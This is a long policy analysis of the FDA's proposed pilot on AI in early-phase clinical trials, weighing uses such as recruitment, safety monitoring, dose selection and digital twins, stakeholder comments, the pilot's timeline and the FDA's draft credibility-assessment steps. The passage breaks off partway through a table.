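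The two workflows probably explain much of the disagreement about time. Unlu's staff skipped every chart that the tool had rejected, which saved time but meant that nobody would catch a patient the tool wrongly excluded. *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* (2026) pooled studies of tools that pick out eligibility criteria in patients' records and found a sensitivity of 80%, so the tools missed about one relevant item in five. CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* attributes 28% of one cancer-matching system's errors to missing structured data, often because a record implied that a patient met a criterion without stating it.

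It is also unclear how well these results apply to early-phase trials. Unlu's patients were joining a study of how to deliver established heart failure treatment, and Parikh's study used past charts and enrolled no one. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) describes a tool built for Phase 1 cancer trials but tested only on synthetic cases. Results can also vary widely between protocols. In *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification* (2025), the now outdated ChatGPT-4.0 found anywhere from none to all of the suitable patients, depending on the breast cancer trial. Newer models should do better, but a pilot would still need to check each protocol separately.

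Better searching can raise enrollment only so much, since more than nine in ten of the patients whom either method found eligible in Unlu's study did not enroll. The Milken Institute argued that poor enrollment is mainly a problem of infrastructure, incentives and access, and that traditional criteria exclude as many as 70–90% of real patients with a condition. AI might also help sponsors loosen those criteria. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (2026) describes Trial Pathfinder, a method that uses real patients' records to estimate how looser criteria would affect a trial's survival results. Sponsors could make less use of it in first-in-human trials, where they often have good reason not to give frail people a drug they know little about.

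### Safety monitoring

The potential benefit is larger in safety monitoring, but there is much less evidence for it. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) describes software that would continuously analyze incoming data for early signs of harm. The paper's table gives examples of proven benefit in adaptive enrollment, eligibility screening and endpoint adjudication, but none in safety monitoring.

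Endpoint adjudication comes closest. In many large trials, a committee of doctors reads the records to decide whether an event, such as a hospital stay, was due to heart failure. As Aggarwal and Bhatt recount, Martí-Castellote and colleagues (2025) ran a language-processing model on 1,597 possible events from DELIVER, a heart failure trial. Its decisions matched the doctors' in 83% of cases, and its sensitivity was 88%. When human reviewers took over the 16% of cases the model had marked as uncertain, agreement rose to 91%. The estimated effect of the drug hardly changed (a hazard ratio of 0.76 instead of 0.77).

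A large trial can tolerate a sensitivity of 88%, because the missed events fall in both treatment groups and largely cancel out. With six patients on one dose, they don't. In the "3+3" design, two severe reactions at a dose should stop the investigators from going higher. If software were the only check and caught each reaction with 88% probability, it would miss at least one of the two about 23% of the time, and the next patients might get a higher dose. The DELIVER task was also easier in one respect, because someone had already picked out the events to classify, while a safety monitor has to notice things that nobody has flagged. For both reasons, the pilot should run such software only alongside normal reporting.

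ACRO breaks the response to a reaction into five points in time: the event, its entry in the trial database, coding (translation into standard medical terms), review and action. It expects AI to do little to shorten the delay between the event and its entry, which depends on how busy clinics work, but more to speed up coding and review. For example, if entry takes three days, coding two, review five and action one, the whole response takes 11 days. If AI halves the time for coding and review, the total falls to seven and a half days, which still includes the three days for entry.

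Software that takes data straight from the electronic health record, as Paradigm Health's does, could also shorten those three days, but much of that gain would come from changing the data source. ACRO similarly writes that better data capture may often improve safety more than better analysis.

### Dose selection

Dose selection is a different case, because statisticians have worked on it for decades and AI would have to improve on what they already have. Under the 3+3 rules, if each patient has a probability *p* of a severe reaction at a dose, the chance that the investigators go past it is

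(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)⁵

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients has a reaction. The second is the chance that exactly one of them does, 3*p*(1 − *p*)², times the chance that none of the next three does, (1 − *p*)³. At *p* = 0.3, the sum is 0.343 + 0.151, or about 49%.

| True rate of severe reactions | Chance of going past the dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
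| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

Investigators therefore have about a 50% chance of going past a dose that seriously harms 30% of patients. The design can also be too cautious. If each of the three lowest doses harms only 10% of patients, the trial has a 26% chance of stopping before it reaches the fourth, which may be the first dose that works.

These errors are so common partly because investigators look only at results from the current dose. In a model-based design, they use the results from every dose tested so far. The best-known version, the continual reassessment method, dates from 1990. The trial team sets a target rate of severe reactions, estimates how the risk might rise with the dose, and updates the estimates after each group of patients.

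Here is a simplified version with a target of 30%. Before the trial, the team considers three descriptions of the drug equally likely.

| Description | Risk at dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| As expected | 5% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Harsh | 10% | 20% | 35% | 55% |

Suppose two trials have each just treated six patients at dose 3, and in each, one patient had a severe reaction. In Trial A, nobody reacted at the lower doses. In Trial B, one patient in six reacted at each lower dose. The team calculates how probable these results would be under each description of the drug. For Trial A, the figure for a mild drug is 0.98³ × 0.95³ × 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or 0.048. It is 0.041 if the drug is as expected and 0.015 if it is harsh. These figures leave out a factor of six that all three share. Dividing each figure by their total gives the updated probability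 of each description.

| | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reactions at doses 1, 2 and 3 | 0 of 3, 0 of 3, 1 of 6 | 1 of 6, 1 of 6, 1 of 6 |
| Probability that the drug is mild / as expected / harsh | 46% / 39% / 15% | 12% / 43% / 45% |
| Estimated risk at dose 3 | 18% | 26% |
| Estimated risk at dose 4 | 31% | 42% |
| Decision under 3+3 | Go to dose 4 | Go to dose 4 |
| Decision under the model (closest to 30%) | Go to dose 4 | Stay at dose 3 |

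The model separates two situations that the 3+3 rule treats the same. It can still go wrong, especially if the real drug resembles none of the descriptions. Statisticians usually simulate thousands of trials beforehand to see how a design performs, and add safeguards such as a ban on skipping doses.

None of this requires machine learning, although a program that recommends a dose would probably count as AI under the broad legal definition the FDA uses. It is also not new to the FDA, which in 2021 accepted a simpler related method, the Bayesian optimal interval design, as fit for purpose in dose-finding trials. The agency has since issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, in which researchers update prior estimates as data arrive. Duke-Margolis (2026) welcomed the draft guidance in separate comments.

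Machine learning could provide better starting estimates, drawn from animal studies and related drugs. It could also help researchers learn more from each patient by using blood levels of the drug, trends in laboratory results, and milder side effects that a 3+3 trial does not count. But it would not increase the number of patients, and small groups make it hard to tell a safer dose from a more harmful one. If a dose severely harms 10% of people, the chance of seeing no more than one severe reaction among six is 89%. If the dose harms 30%, the chance is still 42%. Any method that uses only those counts has the same difficulty, and a flexible model with dozens of inputs and only 20 patients can easily fit noise instead of a real pattern.

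An AI dosing tool in the pilot should therefore have to do better than a good model-based design, since beating 3+3 would prove little. ACRO would allow AI support for dose escalation only with mandatory human review and escalation rules fixed in advance. According to Al-Faruque, BIO asked whether an AI recommendation on dosing or safety would trigger a protocol amendment. Fixed rules would partly answer that question. If the protocol already contains the rule and the list of doses, following the recommendation doesn't change the protocol. A recommendation for a dose outside the list could still require an amendment.

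### Go/no-go support and digital twins

Support for go/no-go decisions is the hardest of the four uses to test. If a sponsor drops a drug because a model predicted it would probably fail, nobody finds out whether the model was right. If the sponsor continues, the outcome may not be known for years, and many other things will have affected it by then. Aggarwal and Bhatt include no study of this use among their examples of benefit.

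Unlearn has made a detailed proposal for this use, based on its digital twins, which are predictions of how each participant would do without the new drug. Its model makes these predictions from data collected before treatment. In a small trial without a control group, the sponsor can compare the actual results with the average of the twins. This average also reflects the people in the trial, who may be older or sicker than the average patient in past studies.

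Suppose 20 people with a progressive nerve disease all take a new drug. Their digital twins predict an average loss of 6 points on a scale of physical function over six months, but the participants lose an average of only 4. The drug seems to have prevented 2 points of decline. If individual results typically differ from the predictions by 5 points, the average for 20 people has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the benefit is promising but far from certain.

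Now suppose standard care has improved since doctors treated the patients in the model's training data, and people like these would have lost only 4.5 points without the drug. The true benefit is half a point, but comparing participants with their twins makes it look four times as large. Recruiting more people would not correct this. With 80 participants, the standard error falls to about 0.6, but the 1.5-point error from the outdated data remains, so the sponsor would be more confident in a wrong estimate.

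The benchmark can mislead in the same way if participants differ from the training patients in some respect the model has no data on, if clinicians now use the rating scale differently, or if people do better simply because a trial team looks after them closely. Rare diseases are a particular problem because sponsors have the most trouble recruiting a control group and the model's developers have the fewest past patients to learn from. In Phase 1 studies of healthy volunteers, the twin has no disease to predict.

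A randomized control group removes most of this error, because the twins in both groups will be wrong by about the same amount. Unlearn accepts that a twin does not replace a randomized control, and presents the benchmark as an addition to the planned analysis. ACRO similarly would treat digital twins and simulations as evidence that complements patient data but cannot replace it.

Unlearn also suggests using the twins to check data quality. If participants at one site deviate from their twins' predictions far more than those elsewhere, the site may be recording data incorrectly, and the sponsor could find out weeks or months before the database lock. This seems a safer use, since an alert only leads someone to look more closely. The data may be correct, for example if the site is a hospital that treats unusually sick patients.

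The company's other use case is a twin of the whole trial. As Phase 1 or early Phase 2 data arrive, the model adjusts to them and simulates possible designs for the next phase, so the sponsor can choose the patients, endpoint, length of follow-up and number of participants before the current phase ends. This could shorten the gap between phases, but it risks basing the next trial's design on lucky early results. The number of participants a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect it is trying to detect. If early data suggest a benefit of 6 points and the true benefit is 4, a trial designed from the simulation will have only 44% of the participants it needs. Such overestimates are common because sponsors continue with the drugs whose early results looked good, and some of those results were due to luck.

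Unlearn recommends that the pilot focus on digital-twin benchmarks and live trial simulation. It develops these methods, so it would benefit greatly from FDA endorsement. It cites a 2022 qualification from the European Medicines Agency and supportive 2023 FDA guidance. The European opinion covers a method that uses the twins' predictions to make randomized Phase 2 and 3 trials more precise. It does not show that twins are reliable without a control group, which is when they would be most useful in a small early-phase trial.

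### Competing rules for choosing

PhRMA, BIO and ACRO each proposed a way to choose among the uses. PhRMA asked the FDA to test AI across different disease areas and give priority to broadly applicable examples that can produce lessons soon, as Al-Faruque reported. To judge whether a tool is mature enough, the FDA would consider whether anyone has already assessed it for the proposed context of use (its specific role in the trial) and whether the use would advance regulatory decisions. These criteria would keep untried software away from patients. They would also favor companies whose tools the FDA already knows, and the agency may not learn much from a pilot that admits only such tools.

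BIO wanted the pilot to focus on safety and be limited to uses that fit the FDA's existing authority and decision-making role. That suggests including safety monitoring and dosing, which the agency already reviews, but not software that helps a hospital search its own records or AI that informs a sponsor's private decision about whether to pay for Phase 2. The FDA's notice had, however, asked about such Phase 2 decisions.

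ACRO would keep the pilot open to all disease areas but have each participant name a single primary use, with endpoints set in advance and controls in proportion to the risk. It would start with safety surveillance in cancer trials. It argues that this would test the basics, including whether data arrive intact and whether a blinded trial stays blinded, before anyone automates riskier statistical decisions. ACRO also has an interest in the choice because, as it points out, contract research organizations carry out three of the uses on its priority list.

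| Use | PhRMA's rule | BIO's rule | ACRO's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Good fit: broadly applicable and already tested | Weak fit | On the priority list |
| Safety monitoring | Broadly applicable, with little prior evidence | Good fit | First choice, in cancer trials |
| Dose selection | Better for established statistical models than for new AI | Good fit | Allowed with human review and fixed rules |
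| Go/no-go support | Relevant to regulators, with little prior evidence | Fits the FDA's decisions but not sponsors' | Digital twins only as added evidence |

ACRO's single-use requirement is the easiest of these ideas to adopt. It works with either of the other rules and would keep the effects of different tools separate.

The time an AI tool might save is a poor basis for choosing which uses to test. Duke-Margolis cautioned that not every decision benefits from being made faster. Suppose investigators in a dose-escalation trial must watch each group of patients for 28 days, and then take three days to decide whether to raise the dose. Software that cuts the decision to one day saves two days out of 31. Saving much more would require shortening the observation period, and the investigators would then miss reactions that take weeks to appear.

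ACRO adds that many early-phase delays are "operational rather than algorithmic", and suggests assessing AI alongside improvements that don't need it, such as a simpler start-up process. The FDA is already trying one such approach in its separate Expedited IND pilot, announced as part of "Operation Trialblazer" (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). The operational tasks that AI does help with may be routine. ACRO's examples include re-creating a trial's visit schedule in several computer systems and reconciling side-effect data between hospital, trial and safety databases.

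Safety surveillance in cancer trials, ACRO's choice, is on balance the best place to start. It fits BIO's rule, the FDA has the most to learn there, and the software can run alongside existing monitoring without controlling anyone's treatment. Recruitment is a sensible second choice, because results come quickly and researchers can randomize patients' charts, as Unlu and Parikh did. However, findings from cancer trials may not carry over to other diseases. In a trial for high blood pressure, for example, severe reactions should be rare, so software that works well in cancer trials might produce mostly false alarms.

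## Choosing participants, terms and a timetable

The FDA did not say what kinds of companies or hospitals it wanted for the pilot, and left commenters to suggest selection criteria. A large cancer center is the easiest place to test AI safety software because it has orderly records, research nurses, and engineers who can repair a broken data link.

### Leading centers or a broad mix

The argument for starting with leading centers is that their failures are easier to interpret. If software misses a severe reaction because a clinic took ten days to enter it, the FDA learns more about the clinic's staffing than about the software. ACRO thought it might help to begin with digitally mature organizations, and would give priority to technologies already in clinical use. Even strong hospitals need time to adopt the software. Emma Meagher of the University of Pennsylvania told Schell that it was too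 early to promise efficiency gains, because setting up the system takes time and staff at both the sponsor and the site have to learn it.

A pilot confined to such places could not show whether the software works with patchy records, whether staff with no data scientist to call on would notice its mistakes, or whether an ordinary hospital could afford to keep it running. The results might also understate the benefit, because a cancer center that already pays coordinators to read charts may gain less from screening software than a community hospital where nobody has time to read them.

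The Milken Institute wanted the FDA to treat breadth as a design requirement. Its letter, from the FasterCures program, recommended:

- at least one site that is community-based or otherwise outside the academic medical centers
- selection in tiers according to an organization's AI maturity, instead of a single threshold
- diseases other than cancer and rare diseases
- trials that investigators start themselves, alongside those that companies sponsor

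One community site is better than none, but the FDA could not learn much from it. Suppose a tool fails at 30% of community sites because their records are too incomplete. A pilot with one community site has a 30% chance of including a site where the tool fails. With five sites the chance is 83%, and the FDA could also start to see what the failing sites have in common.

Early-phase trials are small, which limits how many sites each can use. A trial of 24 patients at eight hospitals has only three patients at each, so the FDA would do better to choose different kinds of site for different trials. Some first-in-human studies also need a unit with overnight staff and emergency care. ACRO suggested a hub-and-spoke model, in which an academic center works with community sites it already knows. In a cancer trial, for example, a local clinic could find the patient and take weekly blood samples while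 the academic center gives the drug. The software would then have to handle the clinic's records without the clinic having to manage a first dose.

ACRO and the Milken Institute disagree mainly about when the pilot should include community and independent sites. The Milken Institute wants them from the start. ACRO would add them in later phases, though it accepts that testing only at well-resourced sites risks validating AI in ideal conditions. The Milken Institute's position is safer because later phases of government pilots do not always happen, and a data link built around one famous hospital's systems may be expensive to rebuild for other sites.

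Community sites would need help to join early. The Milken Institute asked the FDA to match technical assistance to each site's needs and to publish an open data format for sending signals, so that small hospitals would not have to pay for custom connections. It also wanted the FDA to require electronic consent forms, but said in the same letter that community sites lack standard electronic consent platforms. Only about 40% of studies used such platforms as of 2025. Unless the FDA or the sponsor supplied the software, the requirement could exclude the sites that the Milken Institute most wants to include.

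Institutional review boards, the ethics committees that must approve each trial, could cause another delay. Few have much experience judging AI tools, according to the Milken Institute, and those serving community sites tend to have fewer resources.

Premier likewise asked the FDA to give priority to community health systems and underserved populations. It also asked several legal questions, including how anti-kickback rules would apply. These US rules restrict payments and gifts that might reward someone for referring patients covered by federal health programs. A hospital that accepts free screening software from a sponsor and then sends patients to that sponsor's trial would want to know beforehand that the arrangement is legal. A small hospital might decline the software because it lacks the lawyers that big academic centers have to check this.

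#### Tiers and sponsor size

ACRO also proposed tiers, in which teams new to AI would start on a foundational track with simple, guided uses and more experienced organizations would take on advanced analytics or AI agents. This is sensible for safety, but it could make sites harder to compare. If community hospitals use AI only to check forms while cancer centers use it to detect severe reactions, the FDA can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the site or the task. All tracks should share at least one use, and safety surveillance alongside ordinary monitoring would be a low-risk choice.

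ACRO wanted the sponsors to be a representative sample of emerging, mid-size and large drug companies. It cited figures from the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a large CRO, showing that emerging companies started 68% of trials in 2025 and originated 61% of that year's new drugs. A pilot made up of companies like AstraZeneca and Amgen would therefore miss the firms that start most trials. ACRO suggested reserving places for small companies and offering to pair them with an experienced operations partner.

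The FDA probably needs to reserve places by company size. If it ranked all applicants together by readiness, large companies would take most of the places, because they can afford staff to prepare validation plans. In a pilot with nine places, the FDA could reserve three for each of three size groups and rank applicants within each group.

### Contract research organizations as participants

ACRO's most specific request was for the FDA to name CROs as "eligible direct participants" rather than treat them only as sponsors' subcontractors. It argued that small companies mostly get AI through CROs and specialist vendors, and that a CRO can test the same tool across many sponsors, hospitals and protocols. The second argument is strong, because testing one tool in four companies' trials might show whether it works in more than one setting. If nine sponsors each used a different tool, the FDA would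 see how each tool worked for only one sponsor.

The request also serves ACRO's members, who would gain standing with the FDA and could advertise it. The letter is not quite consistent about the urgency. ACRO writes that CRO participation "cannot be optional", but elsewhere lists CROs among the wider group whose involvement will become essential as the pilot grows.

The FDA planned to recruit sponsors through their product applications, which CROs don't normally have. A CRO also can't enter a client's trial in a pilot without the client's agreement, and ACRO itself would leave decisions about the experimental drug with the sponsor. A joint application would handle both problems. The CRO would describe the tool once, and each sponsor would enter its own trial and remain responsible for it.

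ACRO also asked how companies could submit "platform-level" validation data that several trials could cite. The FDA already has a comparable arrangement for manufacturing. A supplier can put confidential details in a drug master file and authorize the FDA to consult it when reviewing a drug company's application, without having to show the contents to the drug company. A similar file for an AI tool would let a small sponsor use a vendor's evidence while the vendor kept its details confidential. The sponsor would still have to check that the tool worked in its own trial.

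The FDA has been more open to CROs in the Expedited IND pilot, which it proposed in June with both academic medical centers and CROs as possible partner institutions (FDA, 2026). Those partners help prepare applications but do not replace the sponsor.

### Trade secrets, meetings and shared lessons

Unlike an ordinary trial, the pilot might let FDA staff see how a company's AI works and where it fails, perhaps years before the drug reaches the market. Al-Faruque reported that PhRMA told the FDA companies would need to know how the agency would protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information before they felt confident taking part. BIO asked what would protect proprietary data that becomes part of an AI system. Erin Delaney set out the view of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that sponsors should not have to disclose source code, training data or model weights (the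 numbers that a model learns in training). They would instead provide validation summaries and model cards, which are short descriptions of what a model is for and how well it performs.

PhRMA also wanted the FDA to meet with participants before the pilot began. These meetings could settle which staff would see the AI's output, what they could use it for, and how a company could leave the pilot. PhRMA's other request was that the pilot not replace or delay ordinary FDA meetings. This request matters most to small firms. The FDA aims to hold a pre-IND meeting within 60 days of a request, and if the pilot keeps its reviewers too busy to do so, a company with a year's cash can't wait much longer.

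The FDA would have to act if the pilot revealed that a drug was hurting people, whatever the agency had promised about the pilot being experimental.

#### Why publication needs to be a condition

Several commenters wanted the FDA to publish what it learned from the pilot. The Milken Institute proposed requiring participants to produce a public, structured report of lessons learned. It also asked the FDA to publish a synthesis of the reports before expanding the pilot or drafting guidance based on it. Duke-Margolis saw the pilot as a chance to bring competing companies together in public workshops, and suggested that the FDA share any frameworks it developed for weighing benefits against risks. ACRO proposed that each participant file a report at the end, and that the FDA combine the reports and publish the result without names.

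The FDA can't easily add publication terms later, because its regulations generally bar it from even confirming that an IND exists unless the company has already made that public. So participants would have to agree in writing, before they join, to what the FDA may publish.

If publication were voluntary, failures would be the results most likely to go unreported. Suppose ten companies test safety software, and it helps in five trials, makes no difference in three and does harm in two. If only the five companies with good results publish, the software will appear to work every time. ACRO's proposal that interim reports document failures as well as successes would prevent this if it applied to every participant.

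Leaving out companies' names gives them only limited protection. Most trials appear in public registries, and a pilot of ten sponsors may include only one small company with a gene therapy, which a competitor could identify from a one-sentence description. It would be more honest to tell companies that others may recognize them, and to limit what each report contains.

#### An arrangement that could serve both

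The demands for secrecy and publication mostly concern different information, so they conflict less than they appear to. Other companies and hospitals need to know what a tool did and how often it was wrong, and they can learn that without seeing its code.

| Who would have it | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | The tool's purpose and version, the kind of site, the measure chosen in advance, the result, the number of missed events and false alarms, staff time, and any reason for stopping early |
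| The FDA and the participant | Validation data, detailed records of errors, and unpublished results about the drug |
| The participant or its vendor only | Source code, model weights, training data and identifiable patient records |

An independent evaluator could check the tool without taking any material from the last row. ACRO mentioned secure enclaves (locked computing environments) and attestations by outside evaluators. The evaluator would bring test cases the developer has never seen, run the tool on them inside the enclave, and take away only the scores. ACRO also suggested computing results within each company's own systems and combining only the totals, which would avoid moving trial records to a central database.

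Some overlap would remain. If the FDA reported that software correctly flagged four severe reactions in a trial of 12 people, investors would also learn that there were at least four. The FDA could delay that part of the report until the sponsor has published the trial's results, or combine results from several trials. But it should set a deadline for release, since a sponsor that drops a drug may never publish.

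### How long the pilot should last

Duke-Margolis objected that a proposed timeline of three to six months was short for the information the FDA wanted. The FDA gave no length in its notice or press release, so the figure probably came from the Industry Day. Officials there suggested that sponsors could save time by adapting projects already under way. Duke-Margolis replied that companies would need guidance on which parts of their current projects the FDA considered most adaptable.

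The objection is hard to answer because the FDA (2026) itself wrote in September that a first-in-human trial may take up to two years to complete in the United States. A six-month pilot could cover a quarter of a trial that long.

The calendar below compares two simplified cancer trials, one new and one ongoing, that test rising doses in successive groups of three patients. Each group takes six weeks, two to recruit and four to observe. The new trial needs six months for contracts, ethics review and preparation, and then treats eight groups. The ongoing trial takes three months to add the AI tool and has four groups left. In both, Phase 2 starts six months after the last group finishes.

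| Time since selection | New trial | Trial already under way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Still preparing | Tool ready, no results |
| 6 months | Ready for the first patient | 6 patients observed with the tool |
| 12 months | 12 patients observed | All 12 remaining patients observed; sponsor planning Phase 2 |
| 18 months | All 24 patients observed | Phase 2 under way for 3 months |
| 36 months | Phase 2 under way for 13 months | Phase 2 under way for 21 months |

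In six months, then, the FDA could learn nothing about patients from the new trial and only a little from the ongoing one. If a fifth of patients have a severe reaction, ten ongoing trials would produce about 12 such reactions in that time. If the software caught 11 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%, so the FDA couldn't tell whether the software was useful or dangerous. Ten new trials followed for 18 months would produce about 48 severe reactions, and if the software caught 44, the range would narrow to roughly 80–98%.

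Adapting ongoing trials is the only way to get clinical results from a very short pilot, but it limits what the FDA can test. This approach suits software that works in the background, such as safety surveillance or checks for missing data. It doesn't suit recruitment if a trial has stopped enrolling, as AstraZeneca's apparently had. Introducing a new dosing method halfway through is a worse fit, because the early patients would have been dosed under one set of rules and the later ones under another. Sponsors might also need to amend consent forms and ask the ethics committee to approve the change.

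A short timetable would also affect who takes part. The companies that already have a suitable AI project running are mostly those with money and experience, while a community hospital could spend the whole six months getting connected. The FDA has to allow more time if it wants a wide range of participants.

ACRO recommended a program of 18 to 36 months, with a first period of about 12 months, evaluation rounds of three to six months, and new participants joining along the way. After each round, participants would submit an agreed package of methods, results, incidents and records of human oversight. Checkpoints would follow trial events such as enrollment, a safety review or a decision to raise the dose. ACRO wanted to keep the findings of each round separate from conclusions about the whole program, so that no one would mistake an early success for proof.

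Short rounds make sense for routine tasks because software can screen hundreds of charts or sort hundreds of data queries in a few weeks. For dose decisions, a three-month round would cover only two groups of patients in each trial, so the report might consist mainly of technical problems, though these are still worth knowing about early.

Under rolling entry, a company that joined a 36-month program in its third year with a new trial would have observed at most 12 patients by the program's end, a drawback ACRO did not address. The FDA could avoid this by counting each participant's time from its own starting date.

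A long pilot could also produce outdated results. Over three years, vendors will probably replace most of the models that the first participants use, and ACRO acknowledged that frequent new versions make long comparisons harder. A final report in 2030 on software from 2027 might be of little use to sponsors. The best compromise is probably a 12-month pilot that ends with a public report, after which the FDA would keep collecting a few facts about the same drugs, such as whether Phase 2 results supported the chosen dose. This follow-up would take little staff time, and the FDA would not have to select new participants.

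### What happened to the schedule

In April the FDA planned to launch the pilot in the summer, issue its selection criteria in July and finish choosing participants in August. As of 5 December 2026, it did not appear to have published the criteria, named participants or announced that it had dropped the pilot.

The schedule was tight from the start, and extending the comment period to 29 June made it tighter. The FDA would have had about a month to read almost 240 comments, settle the pilot's objective and write the criteria.

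By then the pilot's leaders had left. Makary resigned as commissioner on 12 May, according to Inquisitr's *Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner* (2026). That was two weeks after he announced the pilot and three days before the Industry Day. Walsh, the chief AI officer, had also left by early June. Kyle Diamantas became acting commissioner in May. President Trump nominated Heidi Overton as permanent commissioner but withdrew the nomination in November, when support among Senate Republicans seemed to weaken.

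On 30 November, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that Sara Brenner would take over from Diamantas, who is leaving the agency. Brenner, a physician who once worked in the FDA's device division, has been the agency's acting head before. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reported that some analysts now expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term. Bettelheim (2026), in *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA chief*, saw the choice as a sign of how much Kennedy's "Make America Healthy Again" agenda will drive the agency's decisions. It is unclear where an AI pilot would rank in that agenda.

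The turnover matters more for this pilot than it would for one run by a review center, because the FDA placed the coordinator in the commissioner's office. The Milken Institute suggested a formal coordinating role for the Center for Clinical Trial Innovation, part of the FDA's drug center. That might make the pilot less dependent on who is commissioner.

Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* on 12 November that the agency had quietly shelved another pilot from Makary's time, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which offered unusually fast reviews. A Makary program can therefore end without an announcement, but this is weak evidence about the AI pilot, because the voucher program was controversial, while the main trade associations supported the AI pilot and mostly wanted more detail.

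#### The pilot that did start

More than seven months have passed since the FDA asked for comments on the AI pilot. In that time, it asked for comments on a different pilot, the Expedited IND pilot, in late June and opened applications on 15 September, about 12 weeks later.

Once a drug company pairs with a research institution in the Expedited IND pilot, the FDA reviews each part of their application as it is ready, instead of waiting for the whole. The agency hopes to find problems before the formal 30-day review begins and so impose fewer clinical holds. Applications to join the pilot closed on 30 October, and in November Diamantas described strong public interest, according to RAPS.

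A company could take part in the IND pilot without using any AI, and most of the work comes before anyone receives the drug. The two programs might still overlap, because Diamantas said the IND pilot would also test whether these partnerships speed up what happens after the FDA allows a trial to proceed. A company could in principle prepare its application through the IND pilot and later enter the same trial in the AI pilot, and the FDA would then have trouble telling which program had saved the time.

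If the FDA issued criteria for the AI pilot in January 2027 and chose participants in February, ACRO's first 12 months would end in early 2028. The full 36 months would run until early 2030, about a year into the next president's term.

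## Governing the AI tools

Companies that join the pilot will need to know what the FDA expects of their software. The FDA's April notice pointed to two existing documents. One is the agency's January 2025 draft guidance on how a sponsor can show that an AI model is good enough for a particular job. The other is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops technical standards. The framework applies to AI in any industry.

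The guidance, FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), still seems to be a draft. FDA's drug center called it a draft in mid-2026 on its web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and the agency appears not to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final version would contain only recommendations, and a sponsor could use any other approach that complied with the law.

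The draft covers AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery and any internal work, such as writing a submission, in which the AI doesn't affect patient safety or the reliability of a study's results. In RAPS's *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*, Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who was a contact for the draft, described a gray area between what the draft covers and what it excludes. AI used to run a trial may never appear in a submission, but FDA inspectors can still examine it. Several of the pilot's likely uses, such as sorting data queries, fall into that area.

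### The credibility assessment, step by step

The FDA defines credibility as evidence-backed trust in a model's performance for a specific context of use. A sponsor therefore has to assess a model again when using it for a new purpose. The assessment has seven steps.

For example, a sponsor might be testing rising doses of a cancer drug at four hospitals. About 30 side-effect reports arrive each week, and a safety physician reads them all within two working days. The sponsor wants to use a language model to put the most worrying reports first.

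In step 1, the sponsor writes down the question that the model will help answer: "Which new reports should the safety physician read first?"

Step 2 is to define the context of use, including any other evidence people will consider. The model will give each report a priority score. It won't judge whether the drug caused the reaction, and it can't close a report. The physician will still read every report within two days.

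In step 3, the sponsor assesses model risk, which is the chance that the model's output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. The sponsor separately rates model influence, which is how much the model's evidence counts relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how severe and how likely the harm from a wrong answer would be. The risk rises with either rating.

In one FDA example, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so every participant has spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The model's output alone would determine who goes home, and a mistake could kill someone, so influence, consequence and model risk are all high. In another example, a model is used to check photographs of vials for the right volume. A wrong volume would also have serious consequences,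 but the manufacturer measures a sample from each batch as well, so the model's influence is low and the model risk is medium.

The model that ranks reports resembles the vial checker. Its influence is low because the physician reads every report. The consequence of an error is arguably high, since a report of a severe reaction could go unread for two days while another participant gets the same dose. Together, these ratings make the risk medium. Another sponsor might rate the consequence lower, because investigators must already report serious events to the sponsor immediately. The FDA offers no numerical scale to settle such differences and expects to discuss them with the sponsor.

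The rating also depends on what the physician does. If the physician gets busy and stops reading the reports at the bottom of the list, the model's influence and the risk both become high, even though the software hasn't changed.

Step 4, planning how to establish the model's credibility, takes the most work. The sponsor describes the model, the data used to build it, and the training method, then plans a test on separate data, such as data from another trial or health system. Here, two physicians could independently sort 500 old reports that the developer has never seen, and the sponsor would compare their order with the model's.

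If a person will work with the model, the FDA wants the sponsor to test the two together. The sponsor should also check whether a physician finds severe reactions sooner with the ranked list than with an ordinary one. Joint testing matters because staff in the chart-screening study by Parikh and colleagues tended to follow the model even when it was badly wrong.

The FDA encourages sponsors to discuss this plan with the agency before carrying it out. It may request very little information about a low-risk model. For a high-risk model, it may request everything on its list and more, and it expects stricter performance standards.

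The sponsor carries out the plan in step 5 and reports the results and any departures from the plan in step 6. For example, if the team leaves one hospital's scans of handwritten reports out of the test because the model can't read them, the sponsor has to disclose that.

In step 7, the sponsor or the FDA decides whether the model is adequate for its intended use. If it isn't, the sponsor can rely more on other evidence, test the model more rigorously or train it on more data, add safeguards, try another kind of model, or narrow or abandon that use. In this case, it would probably be enough to add a safeguard that puts all handwritten reports at the top of the physician's list.

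The FDA worked its two examples only through step 3, explaining that the later steps vary too much between drug programs. ACRO asked it to publish complete examples for the uses that the pilot will test. This would take the agency little work, and companies new to the process would benefit most.

### If the model recommends doses instead

If the sponsor wants the same model to read the same reports and recommend a dose for the next three patients, the sponsor has to start again from step 1.

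| | Ranking reports | Recommending doses |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which reports should the physician read first? | What dose should the next group get? |
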